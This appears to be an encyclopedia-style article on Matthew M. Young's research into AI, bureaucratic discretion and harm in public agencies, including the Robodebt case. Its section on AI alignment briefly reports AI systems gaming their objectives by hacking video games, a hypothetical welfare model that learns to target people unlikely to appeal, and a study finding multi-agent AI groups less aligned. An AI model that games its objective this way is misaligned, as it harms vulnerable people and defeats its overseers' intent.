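# Matthew M. Young on artificial intelligence, bureaucratic discretion and public-sector governance

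## Young's career and the problem of official discretion

Matthew M. Young is an assistant professor at Leiden University in the Netherlands who studies public administration, or how governments organise themselves and carry out their work. Much of his research concerns what happens when public agencies adopt new technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI). Throughout this research, he asks who is deciding a case when an agency hands part of an official's judgment to a machine, and how the person subject to the decision fares.

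Young worked in the technology industry before becoming an academic. According to a biography from the IBM Center for The Business of Government, he earned a bachelor's degree in political science at Berkeley and spent more than a decade in Silicon Valley in software engineering, product management and consulting. He received his Master of Public Policy and his doctorate in public policy and management from the University of Southern California. He then became an assistant professor at Syracuse University's Maxwell School, and was there in April 2020, according to the school's *Young co-authors IBM Center for The Business of Government report on risk* (2020). Leiden University's *Matt Young wins Camilla Stivers Award* (2022) places him at its Institute of Public Administration by June 2022.

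The award was for an article with Johannes Himmelreich, Justin Bullock and Kyoung-Cheol Kim on AI and administrative evil, meaning serious harm that people do in their normal roles, often without seeing that they are doing wrong. In an interview Leiden University published with the news, Young said that living in Silicon Valley had left him "incredibly skeptical" of the claims of people who sell technology, and that in 2018 and 2019 he was often the "doomsayer" among his co-authors. He has written nearly all his work on AI with others, most often Bullock. The articles he wrote alone deal with simpler tools, such as open data in American cities and the 311 systems residents use to report problems such as potholes.

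### Judgment at the front line

Discretion is the latitude an official has in deciding a case. In the United States, for example, a worker who quits can usually draw unemployment benefits only if she had good cause, and no statute can spell out everything that counts. A woman might leave a warehouse job because her employer moved her to nights and she could find nobody to look after her children. A caseworker then has to judge whether she tried hard enough to get another shift, whether she is telling the truth and whether her reason is serious enough, and two honest caseworkers could reach different answers.

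Officials need discretion to apply rules to cases the drafters did not foresee. But discretion also lets a caseworker act on prejudice or take a bribe, and even in an office free of both, the outcome can depend on which caseworker handles the file.

The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave this problem its standard form in *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1969). He defined a street-level bureaucrat as a public employee who deals constantly with citizens, works with considerable independence and can greatly affect those citizens' lives. Lipsky drew mainly on police officers, teachers and lower-court judges, and focused on the strain they work under. A police officer who breaks up a bar fight may arrest both men because he has no time to find out who started it. A big-city judge with tens of thousands of cases a year sets bail knowing little about the defendant. The public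 wants these officials to treat everyone alike and also to take each case on its merits. Some groups want unequal treatment, as when residents call on the police to "clean up" one part of town.

Officials cope by inventing shortcuts, such as rationing their time, favouring the kinds of applicants their organisation prefers, and approving files with little scrutiny. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), Lipsky argued that these habits add up, so that low-level employees in effect make the policy they are supposed to carry out. This problem is harder to fix than prejudice or corruption. Even if an agency hired only fair-minded people, its practice would still drift away from the law, because the caseload leaves them no other way to work.

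Lipsky did not think managers could design the problem away. *Expanded, Thirtieth anniversary edition of Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the Russell Sage Foundation's note on the book's reissue, describes his view that front-line workers keep a zone of discretion for as long as society depends on their judgment. By the time of the reissue, some large agencies no longer depended on that judgment for most of their cases.

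### From the street to the system

The Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis had already described the change in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002). They traced it in two agencies, and their fuller case is the history of Dutch student grants.

Before computers, grant officials knew many of their students, telephoned them to ask how they were getting on and guessed at the income of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. They also decided that a girl needed less money than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. In the mid-1960s the agency bought its first computers, at first only to store records and print decisions. Each automated step forced the agency to formalise the step before it. Printing decisions required standard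 categories of decision, which required a standard assessment, which fixed in advance what information officials had to collect. By the early 1980s officials did little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. A 1986 law then specified the assessment in detail. Clerks typed in the forms, and a person judged a case only if the student objected. Later the clerks began to disappear too, as students entered their own data and the system drew on tax and municipal records.

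The handling of speeding fines changed in the same way, but faster. Until 1990 a Dutch police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge could review it afresh. That year the government moved traffic offences from criminal to administrative law and built a central collection agency around a new information system. Cameras now photograph the number plate and the computer issues a fixed fine. The new law also ended the chance of a reduction for drivers who could prove that a road sign was missing.

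Bovens and Zouridis use the term "screen-level bureaucracy" for the stage at which officials decide cases through computer systems that structure their choices. In the next stage, "system-level bureaucracy", software decides routine cases, and discretion moves to the people who design the system.

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of computing | Supports officials, mainly by keeping records | Leads the assessment of cases | Carries out and controls the whole process |
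| Human part in single cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Core staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Discretion left to the executing official | Ample | Little | None |

Discretion remains even in the last row, because somebody still has to turn a statute into a decision tree, and statutes contain vague terms. The designers of the student-grant system had to decide how to calculate travel expenses, and they wrote their reading of the law into the software. An administrative court later rejected that reading. Applicants never meet the designer, whose misreading of a rule affects everyone to whom it applies, while a caseworker's misreading harms the people whose files she handles.

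Automation brought real gains, such as preventing officials from reducing a grant because the applicant owned a car. Bovens and Zouridis also cited research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where an expert system (software that applies coded rules) supported the whole decision. Most errors arose where the system covered only part of it, because officials relied on it too heavily. In a footnote, Bovens and Zouridis inferred that the screen-level form might be the worst of the three. If so, keeping an official at the keyboard may not be enough to make automation safe.

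Despite these gains, they had two constitutional worries. The first was that a rigid system, unable to take account of an unusual fact, can be as arbitrary as a capricious clerk. The second was that nobody supervised the system's designers, although their work amounted to a kind of lawmaking. They proposed that parliament review how agencies translate statutes into software, perhaps through the national audit office. They also wanted hardship clauses that let citizens raise circumstances for which the software has no field. Finally, they wanted agencies to publish their decision trees, so that citizens could check decisions and challenge the underlying assumptions in court.

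Two Dutch agencies are a narrow base for the argument, and Bovens and Zouridis confined it to "decision-making factories" that process thousands of legal cases. They left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would follow. They expected the change where the law has an if/then form, where one central organisation handles many similar cases, and where lawyers, system designers and efficiency-minded managers share power. A law that tells officials to weigh competing interests is much harder to code.

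Zouridis and Bovens returned to the subject with the legal scholar Marlies van Eck in *Automated Discretion* (2020). They reported that computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that citizens file each year. The "none" in the table therefore describes a pure type, since civil servants still handle a sizeable remainder, such as international cases and those that the software flags as possible fraud. The agencies had also begun to use one another's data. The tax authority enters the income it establishes for each citizen in a national database, and other agencies use that figure to decide means-tested benefits. One wrong figure could therefore lead to several wrong decisions by agencies that had no part in producing it.

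*Automated Discretion* also collected evidence that complicates the 2002 thesis. Studies of inspectors found that they behaved strategically to protect their freedom of choice. Frank Jorna and Pieter Wagenaar concluded that discretion remained at the operational level but was hidden, since an official who controls what goes into the system retains some control over what comes out. Data analysts had also gained influence. They study whole populations of claimants to work out which kinds of case count as risky, and in the view of Zouridis and colleagues they have more than ample latitude in doing so. In *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, Goldsmith and Yang (2025) similarly see AI spreading discretion across levels and roles in city government. This evidence supports the 2002 thesis's account of where new discretion appears better than its claim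 that the old kind vanishes.

Young's work on AI starts from the shift towards system-level bureaucracy. In *Artificial discretion as a tool of governance* (2019), Young, Bullock and Lecy argued that AI was speeding up this shift, and proposed the term artificial discretion for the use of AI to augment or automate an official's exercise of discretion. A year later, Bullock, Young and Wang connected AI and discretion to the form an agency takes. The technology had changed since 2002. People wrote the rules in the Dutch systems, and a court could read a rule and strike it down. A machine-learning model derives its pattern from past cases, so its output depends on the data as well as on the designer's instructions. In the 2022 interview with Leiden University, Young called the basis of such outputs "an often-confused admixture" of what people ask for and what they train the tools on.

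### Handbooks, a practical guide and current work

Young is also one of the seven editors of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, with Justin Bullock, Yu-Che Chen, Johannes Himmelreich, Valerie Hudson, Anton Korinek and Baobao Zhang. Their fields include public administration, philosophy, international affairs and economics. The handbook was online by February 2022, and Oxford University Press published the complete edition in 2024. Its stated aim is to define the field and address its main questions. The 49 chapters are arranged in nine sections, from ethical foundations through regulation, public administration, public opinion and economics to domestic policy and international politics.

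The book covers government both as a regulator, which has to control what companies and other organisations do with AI, and as a user, which runs AI systems itself. Hudson's section on regulation includes a chapter by Brian Higgins on the legal elements of a permit programme for AI. On government's own use, Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai assess automated administration, and Kurt Glaze, Daniel Ho and colleagues examine AI in the adjudication of claims at the US Social Security Administration. The two roles can conflict, since an agency that buys a system has an interest in finding it acceptable. The table of contents lists Young and Chen at the head of the two sections closest to government's role as a user, on frameworks for AI governance and on its assessment and implementation.

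Young co-wrote the introduction with the other six editors, and one chapter with Bullock, Hsini Huang and Kyoung-Cheol Kim. That chapter, *The Challenge of AI Governance for Public Organizations* (2022), is about AI inside public agencies and the dangers of dehumanisation and loss of human control. The four draw on Max Weber and Herbert Simon. Weber described bureaucracy in its pure form as a hierarchy of trained specialists who apply general rules. Simon studied how people in organisations decide with limited information and attention, a condition he called bounded rationality. Bullock and colleagues expect human officials to have fewer tasks and managers to have less control over the work. They also expect changes in the structure of agencies, the limits on what decision-makers can know, and the balance between formal and informal communication. They see keeping an organisation's conduct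 in line with public values as a problem in its own right. They concede that both theories may lose their relevance once people and machines staff a bureaucracy together.

Young and Bullock wrote *Risk Management in the AI Era* for practitioners, and the IBM Center for The Business of Government published it in April 2020. The Maxwell School described it as a threefold strategy for public managers considering AI, with practical guidelines for using AI tools and building them into an agency's wider risk management.

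In 2025 Edward Elgar published the *Handbook on Governance and Data Science*, which Young edited with Sarah Giest, Bram Klievink and Alex Ingrams. In one chapter, *Key challenges for the participatory governance of AI in public administration*, Wong, Morgan and colleagues (2025) discuss public participation in governing the AI that agencies use. The handbook is the newest item on Young's Leiden University staff profile, *Matt Young*.

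Young is the contact for *Investigating Institutional Diversity and Innovation*, a Leiden University project that runs from 2024 to 2029 and compares public agencies in Taiwan and the Netherlands. The researchers are studying why agencies adopt AI and how it then affects discretion, and they plan to use interviews, documents, surveys, administrative records and experiments. In earlier research on computing in government, some scholars held that technology curtails discretion, while others found that it can create new discretion. The project's researchers largely side with the first group. They hypothesize that where AI seems to give officials new discretion, features of the system strongly reduce it in practice, perhaps to nothing.

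The project's proposed mechanism is automation bias, the tendency of people to prefer a machine's answer to their own judgment without noticing. An official may have the right to overrule a machine's recommendation but almost never do so. A researcher has to observe what she does when the machine is wrong to find out how much of her formal discretion remains in practice.

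## When AI makes or shapes an official's decision

Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019) wrote their framework to help public managers decide which judgments to hand over to AI and how completely. Their term "artificial discretion" covers both software that refuses a permit by itself and a risk score that a social worker reads before deciding whether to place a child in foster care.

Young and colleagues think AI could reduce several problems with relying on people to do government work. Some are familiar, such as prejudice, corruption and inconsistency. They also point to poor predictions, for example about which small businesses deserve a loan, and to decisions that get worse as officials tire. Even honest and careful staff are expensive when the work is semi-routine, like processing permits. They think AI could reduce all these problems by turning images or text into structured data, finding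 patterns in large datasets, or removing people from a task altogether.

### Sorting decisions by discretion

The framework deals with one decision task at a time, meaning a single use of discretion to make a decision. Young and colleagues compare the AI with an official who decides the same kind of case, in the same conditions, without AI. This is a fair test because an agency whose benefits model gets one case in twenty wrong can't tell whether the model is worse than its caseworkers without knowing how often they are wrong.

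They grade tasks by how much discretion each one needs. Issuing a parking ticket is narrowly defined. Police officers who step into a domestic dispute follow procedures but have many more options, and designing a new policy is more open still. They also distinguish decisions made by individuals (micro), by teams or organisations (meso), and by the institutions that set policy (macro). The more people a decision involves, the more each person's choices depend on everyone else's.

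Young and colleagues recommend automation for tasks that need little discretion, where it saves money and spares people dull work they tend to do badly. They also consider it suitable where the quality of decisions varies widely between officials. They favour decision support, in which AI advises and a person decides, where the task is less structured, data are scarce or success is hard to define. These recommendations can conflict. For example, police officers probably differ a lot in how well they handle a domestic dispute, which favours automation, but a good outcome is hard to define, which favours decision support.

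Deciding how much discretion a task involves also takes judgment. In 2021 the Netherlands Court of Audit described the Dutch government's algorithms as performing simple tasks, such as sending letters automatically and making an initial selection of benefit applications. In the Leiden master's thesis *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence In the Dutch Public Sector*, Frederiks (2022) applied the 2019 framework to Dutch cases and asked whether these two tasks were equally low in discretion. The doubt seems justified, because an initial selection can determine which applicants get a closer look.

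### Parking tickets and a domestic dispute

Young and colleagues judge each use of AI by five criteria: effectiveness, efficiency, equity, manageability and political feasibility. They took these from Lester Salamon, an American scholar of the tools governments use, such as grants, contracts and regulation. Their examples of a narrow task and a broader one, the parking ticket and the domestic dispute, differ on nearly all five.

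Effectiveness is how well a tool achieves its purpose. Young and colleagues expect AI to do better than people at many tasks that need little discretion, such as reading the amounts on handwritten cheques. Parking enforcement also needs little discretion, since a camera can read a number plate and a program can check whether the driver has paid. A domestic dispute needs more, because an officer has to work out who is in danger from what two frightened people say and what they avoid saying in front of each other. Using AI to search the records of earlier calls to the address might help, but the decisive fact may be one that only someone in the room can notice.

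Their claim about efficiency is much broader. AI costs little per decision and an agency can run it on huge numbers of cases, so they expect it to beat people on cost at any discrete task it can complete, however much discretion the task needs. Whether it can complete the task matters a lot. Parking software can, but a city that uses software to predict violence at an address still has to pay an officer to knock on the door.

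To judge AI on equity, an agency has to compare it both with an ideal of equal treatment and with what officials do now. A parking camera applies the same test to every car, but the city chooses where to put the cameras, and people who park on those streets will get more of the fines. Young and colleagues single out predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it, as a clear equity concern. Risk scores for domestic violence could have the same weakness, because records of past calls depend on who phones the police as well as where violence happens. Nzobonimpa argues in *Artificial intelligence, task complexity and uncertainty* that AI can have serious drawbacks for equity even in simple, routine work.

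Manageability is how easily an agency can run the tool. Young and colleagues argue that automation gives elected politicians more control, since it removes officials who might have aims of their own. But because AI is so easy to scale, governments are also tempted to adopt needlessly complicated schemes. A city with automated parking fines could set a different tariff for every street and hour, and then struggle to explain the fines. In domestic disputes, politicians can already limit an officer's choices more simply by making arrest mandatory. Goldsmith and Yang cite such policies as an example of rigid rules that make officials more predictable even when the result is harmful.

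Political feasibility depends on whether the public considers a use of AI legitimate, and on whether anyone is willing to push it through or block it. Drivers may resent an automated parking fine, but they can usually see which rule it enforces. Police software has met stronger resistance. According to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, the Los Angeles Police Department stopped using PredPol in spring 2020, after a decade. The program forecast where property crime would happen. Residents had resisted it for years, and critics across the country had complained of racial bias. In June 2020, Santa Cruz, California, became the first US city to ban predictive policing.

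People also distrust AI in less dramatic settings. Nzobonimpa cites a study by Ingrams, Kaufmann and Jacobs, involving an AI system for tax policy, which found that people trusted decisions less when AI made them. In another, Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey found that people thought AI more efficient than officials but less capable of applying equity, and generally preferred a human reviewer. However, African American participants who could not choose an African American official might regard other officials and AI as equivalent.

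### Does government have a reason to prefer human labour?

Young and colleagues state that there is "no economic rationale" for the public sector to favour human labour over machines. But they add that AI is typically cost-effective only at high volume, because it is expensive to design and saves money by making each decision cheaper. Suppose a system costs $2 million to build and $1 per file to run, while a caseworker costs $21 per file. The agency breaks even after 100,000 files. If somebody has to check each decision at a cost of $15, the saving per file falls from $20 to $5, and the agency needs 400,000 files to break even. At 30,000 files a year, that would take more than 13 years, and the law might well change in the meantime.

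National governments do have the necessary volume. *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (2024) concerns AI's potential to help automate 143 million UK government transactions. Estimates of the savings are very uncertain, though. Nzobonimpa quotes a 2017 projection by Eggers, Schatsky and Viechnicki that automation could free between 96.7 million and 1.2 billion of the roughly 4.3 billion hours that US federal employees work each year. They valued the time at $3.3 billion to $41.1 billion. Nzobonimpa notes that empirical research on money actually saved is scarce.

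The price of a decision does not reflect all the effects of using AI. Staff need training, which can cost private companies from a few hundred to tens of thousands of dollars per employee, according to Third Way's *How AI Could Play a Role in Making Government Work*. AI also requires data, and Zajko's *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance* quotes Young and colleagues' observation that using large datasets compels governments to expand the systems that collect them. Young and colleagues also warned that automation can distance officials from tasks that might nurture learning and innovation. An agency that automates all its easy cases may have trouble training staff to handle harder ones.

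People can also become more productive without AI. At the US Social Security Administration, the office that handles the last stage of disability appeals asked for more staff and did not get them. It set productivity targets, reorganised the flow of cases and cut the time trainees needed to become fully productive from 18 months to five. Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*, report that cases completed per staff member rose from 94 in 2009 to 146 in 2013 and 161 in 2017. The office did this to free people for more ambitious projects, including its work on AI. If it had compared software with its staff of 2009, it would have overstated the software's advantage. Young and colleagues' claim is a good argument against protecting jobs for their own sake, but an agency cannot use it to predict what automation will save.

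### How AI and the agency change each other

A framework built around single decisions reveals little about the organisation that makes them. Bullock, Young and Wang (2020) asked how AI and the form of a public agency affect each other, and how this changes discretion. They placed agencies on a spectrum from street-level to system-level bureaucracy and examined two very different uses of AI, in health insurance auditing and in policing. Insurance auditors look for improper payments, such as those for treatment a patient never had, and much of their evidence is already in claims records. Police officers were among Lipsky's original street-level bureaucrats, and Bovens and Zouridis had left open whether policing would change in the same way as the Dutch grant office.

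Bullock and colleagues concluded that AI's effect on discretion varies with bureaucratic form in a "nonlinear and nonmonotonic" way. The effect does not change at a constant rate between street-level agencies and those run mostly by software, and it can change direction. AI might, for example, reduce officials' discretion in a street-level agency, increase it in an agency that already works through screens, and reduce it again where software runs most of the process.

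Effects could plausibly differ in this way. Software that ranks insurance claims by how suspicious they look takes over much of the auditor's choice of which claims to examine, but it may leave her more time to judge the difficult ones. A crime forecast can determine which street a police officer goes to without determining what she does there. But comparing two kinds of agency can only illustrate the claim, not establish the shape of the curve, because it takes at least three points to detect a change of direction.

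Bullock and colleagues also suggested that AI may speed up an agency's move towards system-level bureaucracy, even if the agency had resisted it. This could happen, for example, because a model needs consistent records. Staff then have to enter what they learn in standard fields, and whoever designs the fields gains influence over the decision.

The Social Security Administration followed a similar sequence, starting with electronic case management in the 1990s and 2000s. In the mid-2000s it added eCAT, an electronic questionnaire that guides examiners through a disability decision and stores their answers as structured data. The agency's appeals office built a similar tool around a decision tree with about 2,000 possible types of decision. According to Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, eCAT determines the order in which examiners consider evidence, the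 options they see and how they explain their reasoning, though it does not change the legal standard.

In this agency the screens came first, and the data they produced later helped it build AI. That is good evidence that an agency's form affects its use of AI. It is weaker evidence that AI speeds up the change of form, since the agency was already changing in that direction and about 1,500 judges still hear its disability appeals. The change is also not inevitable. Los Angeles gave up its forecasting software after a decade. The US House of Representatives voted $25 million for AI to reduce improper payments in Medicare, the public health insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans, but Third Way reports that the final law did not include the money.

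### An office full of identical officials

Young and colleagues treat differences between officials mainly as a defect that AI can reduce. In *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, Vredenburgh (2023) argues that government AI is often more like an indifferent street-level bureaucrat than the neutral source of information or kind of policymaker that many moral discussions take it to be. An agency that relies on it may end up with the same moral disposition in every case, which is a reason to hesitate before using AI to reduce those differences.

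Suppose a widow applies for a benefit without a required certificate. One caseworker might reject the form, another might call her, and a third might wait a week because he knows the registry is running late. This is unfair, because the result depends on which caseworker handles the form, but it also gives the agency a chance to learn that the certificate is causing trouble. If software rejects every incomplete form, all applicants get the same answer, but no caseworker has a reason to call them and find out why the certificate is missing.

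Sparks and Jayaram, cited in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024), see more to gain from uniform treatment. They argue that automating the work of street-level bureaucrats can promote freedom and equality. A claimant who does not have to please a caseworker is freer in one respect. But given Vredenburgh's objection, an agency should check whether harsh decisions became more lenient or lenient ones became harsher before it counts a fall in variation as an improvement.

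Anastasopoulos, in *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration*, objects on constitutional grounds that automated tools rely on statistical regularities, so they can mishandle unusual cases and weaken a citizen's claim to individual consideration. Anastasopoulos therefore regards the choice of which decisions to standardise as a constitutional question as well as a technical one. If so, the choice is too large for public managers, the intended users of Young and colleagues' framework.

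Goldsmith and Yang are more hopeful. They see AI redistributing discretion among officials and citizens, and argue that as it takes over routine tasks, officials can concentrate on complex decisions and make them with better information. This would partly address Vredenburgh's worry, since the widow's form could go to a person, but someone or some software would first have to recognise that it needed human attention.

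Their mainly conceptual argument also depends on what managers do with the time AI saves. Canadian visa officers already have to meet management's criteria for both quality and performance, according to *Revisiting ‘who gets in’*. If managers fill every saved hour with more files, such officers will have no more time for difficult applicants than before.

### Where people still do better

In 2019 Young and colleagues did not know at what level of discretion people become more effective than AI, and they advised organisations to be cautious, especially with full automation. They thought law suited AI because programs could model case law from legal databases. Fagan and Levmore (2019) concluded nearly the opposite, arguing that huge datasets are rare in law and that nobody should therefore expect AI to outperform people there. Language models have weakened this argument because they are already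 trained on enormous amounts of text, so an agency does not have to build one from its own case files. Fagan and Levmore also warned about omitted variables, and that warning still holds because a model cannot take account of facts missing from the file.

Glaze and colleagues attribute to Young's 2019 and 2020 articles the theory that AI has most impact on tasks with little discretion. They contrast this theory with the Social Security Administration's use of AI in disability benefit decisions, which are a good test because they require so much judgment. At the last step, an adjudicator has to decide whether a claimant could do any job that exists in significant numbers, given her remaining abilities, age, education and past work. The agency developed AI that lets adjudicators check their draft decisions for about 30 kinds of quality problem.

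The case contradicts the 2019 framework less than it first appears to, because Young and colleagues recommended decision support for less structured work. The appeals office had found that nearly all errors were inadvertent and probably came from shortcuts that usually gave an acceptable result. Checking whether a judge has skipped a required step takes much less discretion than deciding whether a claimant can work. The judge's job therefore included some tasks that AI did better and others that people did better.

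Language models have moved that line by widening the range of tasks software can attempt. Goldsmith and Yang write that officials without technical training can now use generative AI to summarise documents, analyse data and write code by asking in ordinary language. Officials can also question an answer and ask again. *Street Level Algorithms* (2019) argues that an official refines her understanding of a rule while deciding a novel case, whereas an algorithm's criteria change only after the decision. But an official can now describe an unusual circumstance to a language model before anyone decides, if she notices it. Goldsmith and Yang cite a 2025 study by Law and Varanasi in which workers in various sectors had become responsible for verifying or overriding AI output.

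Governments still use AI mostly where Young and colleagues would have expected. Goldsmith and Yang quote OECD figures from 2024 showing that 67% of member countries used AI to improve services, mainly through chatbots, document processing and forecasts for managing resources. Only 30% used it in policymaking. These figures measure adoption, so they are not evidence that a language model would judge a disputed claim as well as a caseworker does.

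Agencies will probably face growing pressure to automate such claims before they know the answer. If AI is cheaper at every task it can complete, as Young and colleagues argued, each improvement in language models gives agencies a financial reason to automate more discretionary work, whatever the quality of the decisions. Quality is much harder to measure than cost. Glaze and colleagues point out that many disability policies are open to interpretation and that the reviewers who check decisions also vary, so even the rate at which reviewers send cases back is an unreliable measure of quality.

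Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, propose an experimental method for testing whether it does. An agency could, for instance, show the AI's advice to officials in a random half of cases and compare their decisions with those in the other half. Ho, Martin and Perez regard evaluation as a legal duty, part of the due process that the US Constitution guarantees. If they are right, an agency that lets a language model decide claims must give claimants evidence that the model decides them well.

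## How AI in government can cause harm, and who answers for it

Officials can do great harm while following every rule. Guy Adams and Danny Balfour, American scholars of public administration, called this "administrative evil" in *Unmasking Administrative Evil*, first published in 1998. People take part in it by doing what everyone around them agrees their job requires. A reasonable observer would call the result evil, though usually only well after the fact.

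Petri Virtanen traces the book's inspiration to the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman's work on the Holocaust, and notes that the book also refers to the philosopher Hannah Arendt. The encyclopedia entry *Administrative Evil* (2022) describes the Holocaust as carried out mainly by people acting in organisational roles, under policies that had official legitimacy. A railway clerk who scheduled a deportation train used much the same skills and paperwork as for any other train.

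Administrative evil differs from malice and error. A clerk who rejects a claim because he dislikes the claimant acts from malice. A clerk who mistypes a date makes an administrative error, a deviation from the outcome that law or the organisation's rules require, and a supervisor can find it by checking the file against the rules. But the supervisor will find nothing wrong if a clerk correctly applies a rule that needlessly leaves a sick man without money for food. Adams and Balfour therefore reject the idea that administrative evil consists of sporadic lapses from otherwise ethical practice.

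They also describe moral inversion, in which people come to see harmful work as good. An official who thinks he is protecting honest taxpayers can feel proud of cutting off a benefit, and will resent a colleague who objects. PA Times lists euphemism, stereotyping and appeals to fear among the techniques that cause it.

The concept of administrative evil is hard to limit. *Obeying Nobody* (2026) presents it as the ordinary moral condition of bureaucracy, which algorithms now extend. If that is right, an agency can't use the term to decide whether one system is more dangerous than another. Young and his co-authors needed a narrower concept because they wanted to know when AI makes such harm more or less likely.

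### Evil as an information problem

Young and Bullock wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Evil* (2021) with Himmelreich and Kim. Bullock had suggested the project to Young in 2019 after reading Adams and Balfour's book, according to Leiden University's interview with Young. The four describe the paper as "an ethical framework to analyze the effects of AI in public organizations", as quoted on the Public Management Research Association's page *The Camilla Stivers Award*. Their six propositions, some descriptive and some normative, concern how public organisations' use of AI may cause or prevent unnecessary harm.

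Their main theoretical step was to interpret administrative evil through agency theory, in which a principal delegates work to an agent who may have different aims and usually knows more about the work. Adverse selection arises when the agent knows something relevant that the principal doesn't know when choosing. For example, a company selling a risk score to a child protection agency may know that its data are poor. Moral hazard arises when the principal can't observe what the agent does afterwards. Once the agency has bought the score, its managers may not know whether social workers still think about each family or simply copy the number.

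The four then describe how administrative evil can arise at the level of the individual, the organisation and the wider culture. Child protection can illustrate all three. A social worker who reads the score before meeting the parents may already think of them as a dangerous case. Her agency may divide the work so that the people who know how the score works never hear what happens to the families. And in a culture that prizes measurement, a judge may give the score more weight than a neighbour's account just because it is a number.

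AI could also lower the risk. The same agency might use it to discover that one office removes children far more often than other offices with similar cases, though managers would still have to want to act on that information.

Young concluded in the interview that AI in the public sector would create new harms and worsen existing ones, and that people needed to consider whether to permit its use as well as how to limit and monitor it. He thought it even more important that people look honestly at what their institutions already do to one another. An agency that treats claimants as suspects will probably build software that treats them the same way.

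### The connection with AI alignment

The four also offered their theory as a contribution to research on AI safety and value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) draws the same parallel between a designer who specifies a system's objective badly and an employer whose contract rewards the wrong thing.

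Young, Himmelreich and colleagues (2022), in *Using artificial intelligence to identify administrative errors in unemployment insurance*, describe systems trained to break video game records that in effect hack the game instead of playing it. That example is harmless, but they warn that a system in a public agency may optimise around biases in its training data and harm vulnerable people. Suppose a welfare agency trains a model to maximise the money it recovers per case. The model might learn to select people who rarely appeal, including many who owe nothing.

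*Aligned with Whom?* (2022) cites the 2021 article in arguing that good delegation requires a principal to give the agent sufficient discretion, in addition to the agent being aligned with a stated goal. A caseworker with some discretion can set aside an instruction that makes no sense in a particular case.

There is also some evidence that organisation affects how AI agents behave. In *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 tasks in two practical settings, one of them an AI consultancy. They found that groups of AI agents were better than single agents at achieving business goals, but less aligned. The experiments involved no public officials, so they support the general idea that organisation can be a source of harm more than any claim about government.

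Agency theory has a serious limitation here, because it usually deals with how to make agents serve their principals. In the worst cases Adams and Balfour discuss, the principal's aims were evil, and more obedient agents would have made things worse. Better information would help only if it reached someone willing and able to stop the harm.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of the theory. The royal commission reported in 2023, two years after the four published their article, so applying the theory to the commission's findings goes beyond what they wrote.

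The government began the scheme in 2015 to recover welfare overpayments, and automated it in 2016. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures generally covered a whole year. If a claimant did not supply better evidence, the software divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as their income for each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and drew benefits for 13 fortnights. Suppose also a simplified benefit of A$500 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100. She had no income while on benefits, so she was entitled to the full A$500. The software would assume she had earned A$1,000 in each of those fortnights and was entitled to only A$50. It would then calculate an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850, although she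 owed nothing.

Before automation, officials looked into about 20,000 discrepancies a year. The new system started about that many cases a week. Letters told people to go online and explain the difference, which could mean finding payslips from years earlier. This moved much of the work of establishing a debt from the department's staff to the claimant. Public administration scholars use the term "administrative burden" for the time, effort and distress that such tasks impose on people.

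In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato was invalid. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement in 2021, he said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion in debts from some 433,000 people. The royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

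Each false debt was an administrative error because it departed from the law. But the staff who raised it were following the department's procedure, so checking their work against that procedure would not have revealed the error. In this respect Robodebt fits Adams and Balfour's account closely. The scheme also showed signs of moral inversion, since ministers presented it as protecting the integrity of the welfare system. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw what was happening and warned senior staff in 2017, without success.

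Agency theory fits the top of the organisation less well. Murphy thought a massive blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The royal commission, which had far more documents, found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would not be lawful without new legislation. The proposal that later went to Cabinet did not disclose the problem, so for Cabinet this was a case of hidden information, as the theory describes. But the officials who knew of the advice did not act on it, and calling their conduct an information problem understates their culpability.

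### What machine learning adds

Young, Himmelreich and colleagues use "AI" for systems that draw inferences from data without explicit programming. This excludes Robodebt, which used simple arithmetic. Carney (2023), in *The Automated Welfare State*, uses a broader definition that treats automated decision-making as a subset of AI.

The main causes of harm in Robodebt can arise with any kind of automation, with or without machine learning. The department applied a bad rule at enormous scale, made claimants disprove the result and removed the official who might have noticed that a debt was absurd. Citron and Calo, in *The Automated Administrative State*, describe American computer systems that denied people food stamps and ended cancer patients' Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

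Machine learning makes mistakes harder to trace. Young and colleagues explain that people can generally trace an expert system's decision back to the facts that produced it, but can't do so with certainty for most modern AI, even if they know all the inputs. Training the same initial design on the same data can also produce a different final system each time. A claimant who asks why she lost her benefit might therefore learn that another version of the model, trained the same way, would have approved it.

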